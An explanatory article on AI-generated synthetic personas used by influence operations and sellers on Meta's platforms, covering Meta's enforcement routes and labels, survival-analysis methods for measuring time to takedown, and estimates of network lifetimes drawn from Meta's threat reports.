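# How long AI-generated personas stay online, and why platforms of one company remove them at different times

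## Synthetic personas and the ways platforms act against them

A synthetic persona is an invented person whom an operator presents as real on social media. The operator uses AI to make the face, the biography or the posts, and opens an account in the persona's name. Operators do this to sway political opinion, defraud people or sell things. Some run a single account, while others run dozens for a common purpose, a set called a persona operation. Platforms remove some of these accounts, label others and leave the rest alone.

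A persona needs both invention and pretence, and many ordinary accounts have only one of the two. A dissident who posts anonymously hides a name without claiming to be somebody else. A virtual influencer whose profile discloses that no such person exists is invented but does not pretend to be real. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Disinformation*. They separate distorted content (false or misleading posts), distorted actors (false identities, bots) and distorted processes (accounts that coordinate while appearing independent), and then ask whether anyone disclosed the distortion to the audience. In their scheme, hiding an identity counts as misrepresentation only if the account also pretends to be someone it is not. A persona's posts can therefore all be true, as when a fake nurse shares accurate news articles.

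### Influence networks, sellers and bots

State agencies and firms hired by them or other clients use personas to make political messages seem to come from locals or experts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) lists accounts that operators in Iran and Russia ran as invented nurses, women's rights advocates, students, journalists and former government employees. One Iranian group posed as Americans in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta and drew about 79,400 Instagram followers. A Meta spokesperson called the group's engagement "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*.

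Other operators want money. An AI-made influencer gathers followers with attractive pictures and then directs them to a page where they pay. Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* examined half a dozen such influencers with about one million Instagram followers between them, all of which had grown by posting fake photographs with celebrities. One slideshow with the wrestler John Cena collected over 3.2 million likes. All but one of the accounts had a profile on Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-made personas and lets people pay for explicit pictures of them. Some personas used to make money are only partly synthetic. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) mentions a real German doctor who used a pseudonym and many AI-made health posts to sell books.

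The simplest fake accounts have little or no personality. They add likes, followers and short comments, which buyers get in bulk. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts for a NATO research centre, tested platforms by buying this kind of engagement. About 252 euros bought more than 100,000 fake interactions, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. These bots are not personas, but the two are hard to study separately because operators use them together and published statistics mix them. A for-hire network in Israel, for example, had clusters of automated accounts comment on its main accounts to make those look popular. The fake-account totals in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* include spam accounts and even personal profiles that people made for their pets.

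### What AI now does for an influence network

Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. In the August 2026 report, Meta identified some form of generative AI in every CIB network it described. According to the company, AI content had until recently been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups, and this changed within about twelve months.

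The finding about "every network" covers slight uses of AI as well as heavy ones, so it does not mean that every network ran synthetic personas, and Meta gives no count of those that did. Some operators generated little more than a profile photo. One Iranian network made its graphics with AI but took its profile pictures from real local people. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta calls the most persistent it tracks, makes little use of personas and buys crude ads in volume.

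The most elaborate AI-generated personas are what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas". The operator generates a profile photo, videos in which the same nonexistent person talks to the camera, and supporting material that a curious visitor might look for, such as a biography, research articles and graphics. A Russian network built Instagram accounts like this for the supposed analysts of an invented think tank. The consistency between the pieces is new, and it gives a sceptical user more than a portrait to check, including videos and research papers that seem to confirm the person is real. Another Russian network, aimed at Armenia, also produced videos that kept the look of its generated profile photos, which Meta reckons would once have taken significant manual effort.

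The other change is automation. The Israeli operation connected its accounts to an AI company's API, so that a model wrote comments to fit each post and software published them. Meta had not yet seen hostile operators make extensive use of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, but it expects to have to defend against them.

Despite all this, Meta judges that its defences still work because they look at behavior (technical traces and the pattern of links between accounts), which a better face does not change. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes entirely from networks that Meta caught. A network that hid its behavior well would be missing from the sample, so the sample cannot show how often detection fails. Meta also found the Russian network with the full-stack personas after reviewing information that OpenAI had shared, which is some reason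 to doubt that Meta's own signals would have exposed it, or at least as quickly.

### How an account comes down

The earliest defence is automatic and works at sign-up. According to the commentary published with Meta's enforcement figures, software blocks millions of fake sign-ups a day and catches millions of other fake accounts soon after they open, often within minutes. A persona blocked at sign-up never gets online, and because Meta leaves blocked attempts out of its published totals, the public doesn't learn of it.

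Accounts that get through may sit idle. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that their makers were probably letting them age before using them. Dormant accounts post nothing, so classifiers have no content to examine.

Once an account is active, Meta can penalise it individually. The ordinary penalty is the strike, a mark against the account for breaking a rule. Under the schedule in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, the sequence for most violations runs as follows:

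- A first strike brings a warning.
- Strikes two to six cost the user particular features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time.
- The seventh strike stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days and the ninth for seven.
- From the tenth strike on, each restriction lasts thirty days.

A user who keeps breaking the rules after that loses the account. Meta counts strikes on both Facebook and Instagram but applies these timed restrictions only to Facebook accounts. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a later text from July 2025, describes a shorter path in which Meta may remove an account after five strikes, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. The two schedules are not fully consistent, and a user could not work out from them when Meta would remove a given account.

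Meta gives strikes mostly for posts, so a persona that posts holiday pictures and mild opinions may never receive one. It can still be removed for misrepresenting its identity. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* forbids users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads to misrepresent who they are in order to mislead others. It lists some of the signs that Meta weighs, including repeated changes of name or age, a misleading biography or location, and stock photographs. Meta does not need a series of strikes to act in these cases, and says it works to disable the accounts of people who misrepresent their identity as soon as it becomes aware of them. If Meta does this, a persona spends nearly all its time online either unnoticed by the company or awaiting its decision.

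Meta may also disable an account because of its connections. Its *Account Integrity* policy allows this when the account has the same owner as one already disabled, was created to get around an earlier removal, or has close links to a network that breaks the rules. The policy does not require Meta to act, so the company can leave the owner's other accounts online after removing a persona.

The most laborious way to act against personas is to investigate a whole network as CIB. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* currently defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". An investigation starts from a lead, which may come from the company's own monitoring or an outside tip. Investigators trace the links between accounts, try to establish who is behind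 them, and then remove the fake accounts, Pages and Groups involved. They may leave up real communities that the operators had infiltrated. Afterwards Meta watches for the operators' return and often publishes a summary. The decision does not depend on what the accounts posted, so Meta can remove a network that shares only genuine news articles.

An earlier version of Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so a ring of commercial personas could now qualify as CIB if its operators made enough effort to hide. However, the CIB cases in the August 2026 report are all influence operations, and Meta covers fraud rings in a separate chapter.

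In *Security*, Meta commits to removing each network "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal", which is supposed to make it harder for the network to come back. Outsiders cannot check this directly because only Meta can see the full set of accounts. Meta can also remove only the accounts that investigators find on its own platforms, and many of the networks in the August report were also active on TikTok, X or Telegram. Some networks do come back. Doppelganger went quiet in late January 2026 and was running ads again in March, and one Iranian network kept reserve accounts in case its main ones were removed. Meta concedes that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

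Still, if Meta removes whole networks at once, outsiders should see an investigated persona's Facebook and Instagram accounts disappear at about the same time. If only one disappears, it is more likely that an automatic check or an individual penalty affected that account alone, or that nobody at Meta had connected the two.

### Labels and reduced reach

Platforms don't use any of these routes against a persona merely because its face is AI-generated. Meta's *Community Standards*, which cover Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, apply to AI-generated content as they do to any other, and their identity rule depends on whether an account deceives people. X's *Authenticity* (2025) likewise lists AI-generated profile photos, along with stock and stolen ones, as signs of a fake persona, but only where the user means to deceive. Facebook is stricter than Meta's other platforms. Meta requires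 Facebook users to go by their everyday name, and may restrict or disable a personal account that represents a fictional character, after seeking further information. That rule would also apply to an openly fictional persona, whether a person or a model made the picture.

Meta decided to tolerate AI content in 2024, after its Oversight Board, the panel that reviews its content decisions, ruled on an edited clip of President Biden. A user had looped the clip so that an innocent gesture towards his granddaughter looked improper. The Board agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* recounts that the Board also recommended labeling misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta accepted the advice in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (2024), saying that removal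 risked restricting speech unnecessarily. That May it began attaching labels, which now read "AI info".

Meta applies the label when it detects industry-standard markers of AI in an image or when the person who uploads it declares the use of AI. An operator who wants to deceive people has little reason to declare it. The label also applies to a single post and describes how the picture was made, not whether the person in it exists. Few people interact with the label. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion views of it on Instagram and a little over 60 million clicks or other actions, roughly six for every 100,000 views.

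The other mild outcome is a loss of reach. Meta's *Taking action* describes the company's approach to content as "remove, reduce and inform", where "reduce" means showing people less of content that may not meet the standard for removal. On 31 August 2026, Instagram announced that it would apply this to profiles of AI-made people that lack a label (TechRepublic, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, 2026). These profiles stay online, but Instagram stops recommending them to new viewers. A researcher who only checks whether an account still exists would record no action against such a persona.

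### Two questions

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, and Google owns YouTube and the blog-hosting service Blogger. An operator can put the same persona on all of them with little extra work, but penalties can differ even between platforms with the same owner. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Oversight Board found that repeated violations can lead to a temporary suspension on Facebook, a step that Instagram does not have.

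The first question is how long a synthetic persona usually lasts, measured by its time to takedown, the period from an account's first public activity to its removal. The second is why there is an enforcement gap, in which the same company removes a persona from Instagram but leaves it up on Facebook, or removes the two accounts weeks apart.

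## Choosing when the clock starts and stops

Time to takedown is one date subtracted from another, so it depends on which two dates a researcher picks. A persona's life has at least seven to choose from. Take an invented persona, a nurse called Clara:

| Event | Clara's date (invented) | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator creates the account | 1 January | The platform, and outsiders if the profile shows it |
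| First post as Clara | 1 March | Anyone, until the operator deletes it |
| First rule violation | 1 March (false identity) or 20 March (scam link) | Anyone who knows what to look for |
| First outside notice | 28 May | The platform and the person who reports her |
| The platform identifies the account as fake | 29 May | The platform |
| The platform removes the account | 30 May | Anyone who happens to be checking |
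| The operator returns with a new account | 9 June | Often only the operator |

Clara's time to takedown is 90 days, from 1 March to 30 May. Her detection latency, the time until the platform identifies the account, is 89 days. The platform's response time, which starts at the outside notice, is two days. A company that published only its response time could truthfully report two days for a persona that had posted for three months.

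A persona can also be online only briefly even though the platform responds slowly. Suppose a user reports Marek, another invented persona, on the day of his first post, and the platform removes him nine days later. The platform took more than four times as long to respond as it did with Clara, but Marek was online for only a tenth as long.

Real data on illegal posts show a similar split. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the EU's DSA Transparency Database, where platforms file dated records of their moderation decisions. From the 2024 records, it estimated that an illegal post stayed up for about 31 days on average on Facebook and 87 on Instagram. Yet most platforms report a median time from notice to action of under 24 hours. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects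 or flags the post. They can't measure that part because the database gives publication and removal dates but no detection date, which they want regulators to require.

The start of the clock needs as much care as the end, because an account's creation date is often easy to get but can be badly misleading. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, identified about 212,000 bots that pushed slogans onto Turkey's list of trending topics by posting them in bulk and deleting the posts almost at once. Among the bots still on Twitter in February 2023, 65% had begun this work more than a year after their creation, and 14% within three months. Starting the clock at creation would add that idle time to their lifetimes, and it would raise Clara's from 90 days to 149.

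The first visible post can also give the wrong start date. About 9% of the surviving Turkish bots had nothing left on their profiles, and Elmas could date their activity only because an archive had collected a sample of tweets as they were posted. If an operator buys an old account, its earliest posts may be from a previous owner.

A platform might prefer to start the clock at the first rule violation, since it can hardly remove an account that has done nothing wrong. For a persona, this makes less difference than it might seem, because under Meta's identity rule Clara breaks the rules as soon as she poses as a nurse to mislead people. Starting the clock at her first scam link instead gives 71 days and leaves out the 19 days she spent winning her followers' trust.

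### Accounts, personas and networks

Suppose Clara also has a Facebook account, and Meta removes her Instagram account after 20 days and her Facebook account after 75. The public could then find Clara on at least one platform for 75 days. If she was one of thirty personas in an operation, the operation may have continued after both accounts were removed.

Which unit to use depends on the question. To study the enforcement gap, a researcher has to time each account separately and record which persona it belongs to. For the people a persona deceives, its last surviving account matters more. Whether a platform has got rid of an operator depends on the whole network, and account figures can make the platform look much more successful than it was. In the Turkish case, 95% of the bots that started in a new wave around June 2018 were gone by February 2019. But operators replaced them each time,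 often with accounts created long before, and fake trends were still appearing in April 2023.

Whether a study counts accounts or networks also affects its statistics. The usual methods assume that removals are independent, but a platform that removes forty linked accounts in an afternoon has made roughly one decision. Counting these as forty independent removals makes the result look far more certain than it is. Reporting the number of networks alongside the number of accounts is safer.

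### What counts as the end

A takedown is something the platform does. From outside, other endings look much the same.

An account may disappear because its operator deleted it. *What's in a Name?* (2017) reports that, of a million randomly chosen Twitter accounts, Twitter had suspended 5% and another 12% had been deleted. Counting every missing account as a takedown would give more than three times the actual number of suspensions. Operators of personas may have more reason than ordinary users to delete their accounts, for instance when a journalist starts asking questions.

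The account may also have changed its name. The same study followed accounts that gave up profile names, which other people then took. A researcher who looks up the old name finds either no account or someone else's, and may record a removal that never happened. Researchers can avoid this error by saving the permanent number that the platform assigns to each account and looking that up instead.

Dormancy is harder to handle because a silent account may or may not still exist. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) describes suspended accounts that had stopped posting, but could not establish whether Twitter's suspension stopped them or they had gone quiet earlier. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) uses lasting inactivity as its end point, which suits a study of whether people stay active on a platform, but inactivity is a poor substitute for removal in a study of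 enforcement.

Demotion, such as under Instagram's August 2026 policy on unlabeled AI-made people, needs its own date because it may end most of a persona's exposure without changing the time to takedown.

Even a suspension may be temporary. *I'll be back* (2021) examines accounts that Twitter restored, and mentions the one-week suspension of US congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene in August 2021. A researcher should check again some weeks later before treating a removal as final. A restored account continues its original lifespan, but a new account from the same operator is recidivism and should be timed separately.

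### Disappearance is a poor guide to suspension

Researchers often work from a stream of collected posts without checking the accounts themselves. When an account stops appearing in the stream, they may assume the platform removed it. Elmas (2026) tested that assumption on Twitter in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*

The study began with server logs from Botometer, a free service run at Indiana University that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. The logs record which accounts people checked from September 2020 to June 2023. Elmas filtered out bulk queries, which left about 1.18 million checks on 834,749 accounts, and then searched for those accounts in an archive of roughly 1% of all public tweets.

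An account qualified if it had appeared in the archive during the 90 days before its first check. It counted as disappeared if it did not appear again between 14 and 104 days after the check. For comparison, Elmas used accounts that nobody would check for at least another 120 days. Of 367,244 checked accounts, 17.1% disappeared, compared with 14.3% of the comparison group. Checked accounts were more active to begin with, and when Elmas gave the comparison group the same mix of activity levels, its rate fell to 12.3%.

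So suspicion was associated with disappearance, but how often an account tweeted mattered far more. Among checked accounts that had appeared in the archive on a single day, 46.7% disappeared, compared with 3.3% of those that had appeared on more than thirty days. A 1% sample misses most of a quiet account's tweets, so many of the accounts that disappeared from the archive were probably still tweeting.

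In August 2026 Elmas looked up 5,000 of the accounts directly on the platform, 2,500 that had disappeared from the archive and 2,500 that had not. X, formerly Twitter, had suspended 11.0% of those that disappeared and 13.3% of those that stayed, the opposite of what one would expect if disappearing meant suspension. Of the accounts that had disappeared, 1,742 still existed. Among those with a readable timeline, however, 28.6% stopped posting for good within a year of disappearing, compared with 9.8% of the accounts that had never disappeared.

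These lookups came more than three years after the logs end, and they don't show when a suspension happened. An account that was still posting in 2022 may have been suspended in 2025, under a new owner and different rules. Disappearance might therefore be a better sign of suspension in the first few weeks than the 2026 figures suggest. Most of the checked accounts were also not obvious bots, since only 16.5% scored in the bot-like range. Still, recording the 2,500 vanished accounts as takedowns would have been wrong for nearly nine in ten of them.

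Accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day did worse, with 22.3% suspended and another 18.9% deleted or deactivated. Even among these most suspected accounts, someone other than the platform caused almost half of the losses.

### Accounts whose end nobody saw

Some accounts will still be online when a study ends. The researcher knows only that their lifetimes are longer than the time observed so far, which statisticians call right-censoring. The methods for dealing with it come mostly from medicine, where the event studied is usually a death or a relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) is the standard introduction to them.

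Averaging only the accounts that the platform removed understates survival, because the accounts left out tend to be the long-lived ones. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) measured the error by simulating 1,000 lifetimes with a true median of 25 and hiding the end of about 31% of them. Discarding the hidden ones gave a median of 22.06, while the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps them in, gave 25.09. The error was larger among long lifetimes, where discarding put the upper quartile at 30.42 instead of 35.37.

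The end of the study can also create a false trend in lifespans. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measures the lifespans of accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, from each account's first observed action to its last. The mean falls from 85.0 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest. Accounts that joined near the end of the data could not have had long recorded lifespans, however long they stayed active afterward, though newcomers may also have been less committed.

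Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, had the same problem with suspensions. They collected tweets about the war in Ukraine from late February to late April 2022 and found that Twitter suspended newly created accounts sooner than older ones. Twitter didn't publish suspension dates, so they used each account's last appearance in the data instead. An account created in the final week could therefore show a lifespan of a week at most. Twitter may well have been stricter with new accounts, as they conclude, but some of the difference would have appeared even if it hadn't been.

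Checking accounts at intervals also makes their removal dates imprecise. If an account is online one Monday and gone the next, it was removed sometime in those seven days, and statisticians call its lifetime interval-censored. With monthly checks, a researcher cannot tell a platform that acts in two days from one that acts in twenty. Pournaki, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2025), in *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X*, checked 1,000 heavily retweeting German accounts once, in December 2024, and found 64 suspended and 89 deleted. A single check was enough for their purpose of judging whether the accounts were bots, but it does not show when any of them was suspended or deleted.

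Undetected personas are the worst case because they never enter a study, which makes survival look shorter than it is. Personas that a platform removes within minutes usually don't enter an outsider's study either, which makes survival look longer. Nobody outside the company can say which error is larger.

Researchers who find an account late can partly correct for this by counting it as at risk only from the day they found it. If they discover Clara on her fortieth day, she should count only from day 40, because they could not have found her then if she had disappeared earlier. Counting her from day one makes estimated survival too high, as Alligon and colleagues show in a second simulation. This correction does not account for personas that were gone before anyone looked.

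### A survival curve worked by hand

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve, the share of accounts still online at each age. It goes through the removals in order of age and, at each one, asks what fraction of the accounts still under observation survived it. Multiplying these fractions together gives the curve:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all removal ages tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of accounts removed at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number at risk, meaning those still online and under observation just before that age. An account still online when the study ends counts in nᵢ up to its last observed day, then leaves the count without lowering the curve.

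The ten accounts below are invented. They opened on different dates, and observation of all of them stopped on the same day.

| Platform | Removed at age (days) | Still online at last check (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 60 |
| B | 10, 20, 75 | 40, 90 |

On platform A, five accounts are at risk on day 10 and the platform removes one, so four fifths survive. On day 30 it removes one of the remaining four, and the curve falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. The full calculation goes like this:

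| Platform | Age (days) | At risk | Removed | Share surviving this step | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| A | 30 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| A | 50 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| A | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| B | 75 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.30 |

The median lifetime, the age at which the curve first drops to one half or below, is 50 days on platform A and 75 on platform B.

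Averaging only the removed accounts makes platform B look quicker to remove them than platform A, although B's accounts typically last 50% longer. The four accounts that A removed lasted 40 days on average and the three that B removed lasted 35, but B's average leaves out two accounts that were still online. Treating the accounts still online as though they had ended at the last check gives averages of 44 days for A and 47 for B. This puts the platforms in the right order, but both averages are still too low.

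Ten accounts are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to compare two real platforms. The usual standard error for a Kaplan-Meier curve comes from Greenwood's formula:

SE = S(t) × √( Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) )

For platform A on day 50, the standard error is 0.4 × √0.3, or about 0.22, which gives a 95% interval from almost zero to more than 80%. The standard way to compare whole curves is the log-rank test, which compares the number of removals on each platform with the number expected if both had the same curve. Platform A had four removals where equal curves would give about three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

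The method assumes that accounts that drop out of observation are as likely to be removed later as those still observed. If persona operators lock their profiles when they suspect an investigation, that assumption fails and the survival curve will be wrong, even with more data.

The other is deletion by the operator. Suppose the operator of B's second account deleted it on day 20, before the platform could act. Treating the deletion as censoring pretends that the platform might still remove an account that no longer exists. Kaplan-Meier would then put the chance of removal by day 75 at 60%. The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, which adds up, for each removal, the share of accounts still online just beforehand times the fraction that the platform removed:

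F(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dᵢ / nᵢ

In this formula, S falls with both deletions and removals. The sum is 1 × 1/5 on day 10 plus 0.6 × 1/2 on day 75, or 50%. The error can be much bigger in practice. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem cell transplants in which the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5% when deaths were treated as censoring and 31.6% when they were handled properly.

### When a half-life misleads

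Many studies have too few dates to draw a curve and report a half-life instead, the time after which half of the accounts are gone. The simplest version assumes that every account faces the same risk of removal on every day it is online. With a constant daily rate λ, the curve and the half-life are:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

The removal rate is the number of removals divided by the total days all accounts were observed, including those still online. Platform A had four removals in 220 account-days, a rate of 0.018 per day and a half-life of 38 days. Platform B had three in 235 account-days, a half-life of 54 days. Both half-lives are well below the medians from the curve because these invented removals don't follow a constant rate.

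One can calculate a rate from a single follow-up check. If a share S is still online after t days, then λ = −ln(S) / t. One can compute half-lives this way from the NATO centre's data on purchased engagement. But the formula is most misleading when there is only one check, because it assumes a constant rate and one can't tell from a single check whether the rate was constant.

Calculating a half-life from a single count assumes that accounts are removed at a constant rate, which usually isn't true. Imagine 100 accounts, of which 80 are crude fakes with a half-life of 5 days and 20 are careful personas with a half-life of 200 days. After five days about 60 remain, which gives a half-life of just under seven days for the whole group. At that rate, four or five accounts would be left after a month. About 19 would actually remain, nearly all of them the careful personas that matter most to a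 study of this subject.

Truong and colleagues fitted a constant removal rate to illegal posts and estimated that they stayed up for an average of 31 days on Facebook and 87 on Instagram, which gives half-lives of about three weeks and two months. The constant rate fits short delays reasonably well but fails for long ones, where more posts survive than it predicts, and the researchers call their own estimates optimistic. On YouTube the fitted average ranged from 12 days for hate speech to 2,362 for privacy violations, so a single rate for the platform would describe neither. The data also include only posts that a platform eventually removed, which lowers the estimates further.

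Bulk removals also violate the assumption. In Elmas's Turkish data, Twitter left bots alone for months and then purged thousands at once. About 40% of the accounts were gone whether they had taken part in one attack or more than twenty, which suggests that an account's survival depended more on the dates of the purges than on what it did. A half-life measured between purges would therefore be much longer than one measured across a purge.

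## Reading survival times from company takedown reports

Meta knows when each account it removes was opened and taken down, but it publishes neither date. Its threat reports are still useful for studying survival times because they describe dozens of networks in a fairly standard form. For some of these networks, a reader can combine the reports with outside evidence to work out roughly how long the operation lasted.

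### What Meta publishes about a network

The four reports Meta issued between May 2025 and August 2026 describe 28 influence networks in enough detail to count their accounts. A typical entry gives the number of Facebook accounts, Pages (public profiles for brands or organisations), Groups and Instagram accounts. It also gives the number of followers, ad spending, the country of origin and the countries targeted.

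One entry in the December 2025 report describes a nearly textbook persona operation. Operators in India gave invented people AI-generated faces and biographies and had them post about hobbies and studies as well as politics. Meta found the network through an internal investigation and removed 59 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages and 152 Instagram accounts. About 102,100 users followed the Pages and 74,400 followed the Instagram accounts, and the operators had spent about $3,600 on ads, mostly in rupees. These details aren't enough to estimate how long the personas had been online.

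The closest a report comes to giving a removal date is the period it covers. That period is one quarter for the networks in the May 2025 report and six months for those in the December 2025 report. The March 2026 report covers only influence networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. The August 2026 report covers actions that Meta took "primarily" in the first half of 2026, so some may fall outside it. Clara, the invented nurse, lasted 90 days, so a six-month window for her removal would be twice that long.

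Removal dates used to be easier to estimate from Meta's reports. According to its index of threat reports, Meta published a separate report on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for most months from early 2020 until the end of 2021, so a reader could usually place a removal within about a month. It then moved to quarterly reports and, in December 2025, to twice-yearly ones, with the aim of deeper analysis.

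None of the 28 entries counts a Threads or WhatsApp account, though at least one network used Threads. The March 2026 report describes an Iranian network whose personas included an Albanian cartoonist and a political scientist with a doctorate. The operators extended some personas to Threads, and the report shows one with different profile photos there and on Instagram. The total covers only 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether Meta removed the Threads profiles with the rest.

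The totals also combine removals that happened at different times. Automated systems had removed some fake accounts from all three networks in the May 2025 report, the Chinese, Iranian and Romanian ones, and Meta says this happened before its investigation began in the Iranian and Romanian cases. An investigated network may therefore disappear in stages, even if Meta removes all the remaining parts at once.

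Meta says how it found roughly half of the networks. It usually credits its own investigators, but three leads came from other companies. Google's threat analysts shared information about the Iranian network of May 2025, OpenAI about a Russian network, and an unnamed industry peer about a network that Meta attributes to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. Meta doesn't date any of these tips, so readers can't calculate how quickly it responded.

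### The nine case studies of August 2026

The table lists the nine networks that Meta calls "other case studies" in the August 2026 report. A dash means Meta gives no figure.

| Origin and main targets | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; France and seven African countries | 8 | 24 | 6 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
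| Israel; France, the UK, the US and others | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran; Nigeria, South Africa and others | 23 | 13 | 11 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia; Hungary | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15,200 | – |
| Russia; France and other Western countries | 7 | 9 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the US | 72 | 0 | 16 | – | 500 |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 24 | 0 | 64,600 | – |
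| Iran; Azerbaijan and its neighbours | 15 | 7 | 96 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran; the United States | 4 | 0 | 31 | – | 79,400 |

Seven of the nine networks had accounts on both Facebook and Instagram. They would have been useful for studying the enforcement gap, but Meta did not say which accounts it removed first.

Meta removed 1,212 Instagram accounts and 366 Facebook accounts in these cases, but the Israel-based network supplied 86% of the Instagram accounts. Without that network, the totals are 168 and 151, so the larger Instagram total isn't good evidence that personas are mainly on Instagram or that Meta polices it more strictly.

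The counts also can't be converted into numbers of personas. The Iranian operators who posed as Americans had 31 Instagram accounts and 4 Facebook accounts. Some of the Instagram accounts belonged to the invented people, while others were meme pages that these people supposedly ran. Meta doesn't say how many invented people there were or which of them were on both platforms. In the Ukrainian and Bulgarian case, Meta describes a series of local news Pages but lists no Pages among the accounts it removed. It may have left them up, removed them earlier, or counted them as something else.

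### Putting bounds on a lifetime

When a start date and a removal date are both uncertain, one can still calculate the shortest and longest lifetimes that fit the evidence:

shortest = earliest possible removal − latest possible start

longest = latest possible removal − earliest possible start

Meta gives a start date for only three of the 28 networks, all in the March 2026 report. Meta says one of them, a Russian operation aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, began in August 2025, and it removed the network in the last quarter of that year. Based on those dates, the operation lasted between 31 days (31 August to 1 October) and 152 days (1 August to 31 December). The table gives ranges for the other two using the same arithmetic, reading "early 2025" as January to March.

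| Network | Start | Shortest (days) | Longest (days) | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia; sub-Saharan Africa | August 2025 | 31 | 152 | 30,000 | – | $7,000 |
| Russia; about 20 countries | Early 2025 | 184 | 364 | 238,000 | 36,000 | $49,000 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 2022 | 1,005 | 1,460 | 4,000 | 34,000 | $400 |

The ranges don't overlap, even with such wide bounds. One network lasted at most a few months and another roughly three to four years, under the same company and policy.

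The Iranian network lasted longest and had the most carefully built personas, which listed relationship statuses, schooling and jobs. This fits the idea that careful personas outlast crude ones, but three cases are too few to establish it, and Meta may have mentioned the start date because it was remarkable. The bounds also apply to operations, not individual accounts, and an operator active since 2022 may have replaced most of its accounts.

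An older case suggests that multi-year lifetimes are not extremely rare. Meta says that Liberty Front Press, an Iranian network whose removal it announced in 2018, had been active since 2013.

When Meta gives no start date, the accounts' posts can help estimate a network's age. The Iranian network in the May 2025 report commented on the Paris Olympics, which ended on 11 August 2024, and on Israel's pager attacks the following month. Meta removed it in the first quarter of 2025. If the operators commented on the Games while they were happening, the network was at least 143 days old at removal, counting from 11 August to 1 January.

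Meta says it removed this network before the operators could build authentic audiences. That may be true, but the claim is about followers and is easy to misread as one about speed. The network also stayed online after some warning. In August 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had exposed an operation called STORM-2035, and Meta found links between that operation and this network.

### Dating the Israel-based network

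Meta gives more information for dating the Israel-based network. It says the operators targeted the New York mayoral campaign with a small cluster of automated accounts that posted in local Facebook Groups and commented. New Yorkers voted on 4 November 2025, so those accounts were online by then at the latest. The operators also created brands to attack candidates before the French municipal elections of March 2026.

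Press reports narrow the six-month window for the removal date. Viginum, the French state agency that looks for foreign interference online, detected a campaign around the municipal elections in March 2026. Suspicious accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook were amplifying the campaign's websites, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. In May, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post reported that Meta had removed a network that originated in Israel and "primarily targeted France". Meta therefore probably removed the network between 1 March and 31 May.

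This reasoning assumes that Viginum and Meta were looking at the same operation. Meta has not named a culprit, but it told Reuters that the network was tied to the French campaign. In June, Viginum said an Israeli firm called BlackCore was suspected of running that campaign, interfering in elections in New York and Scotland, and operating in Angola and Togo, according to L'Orient Today. All of these places are in countries that Meta says the network targeted, so the match is strong.

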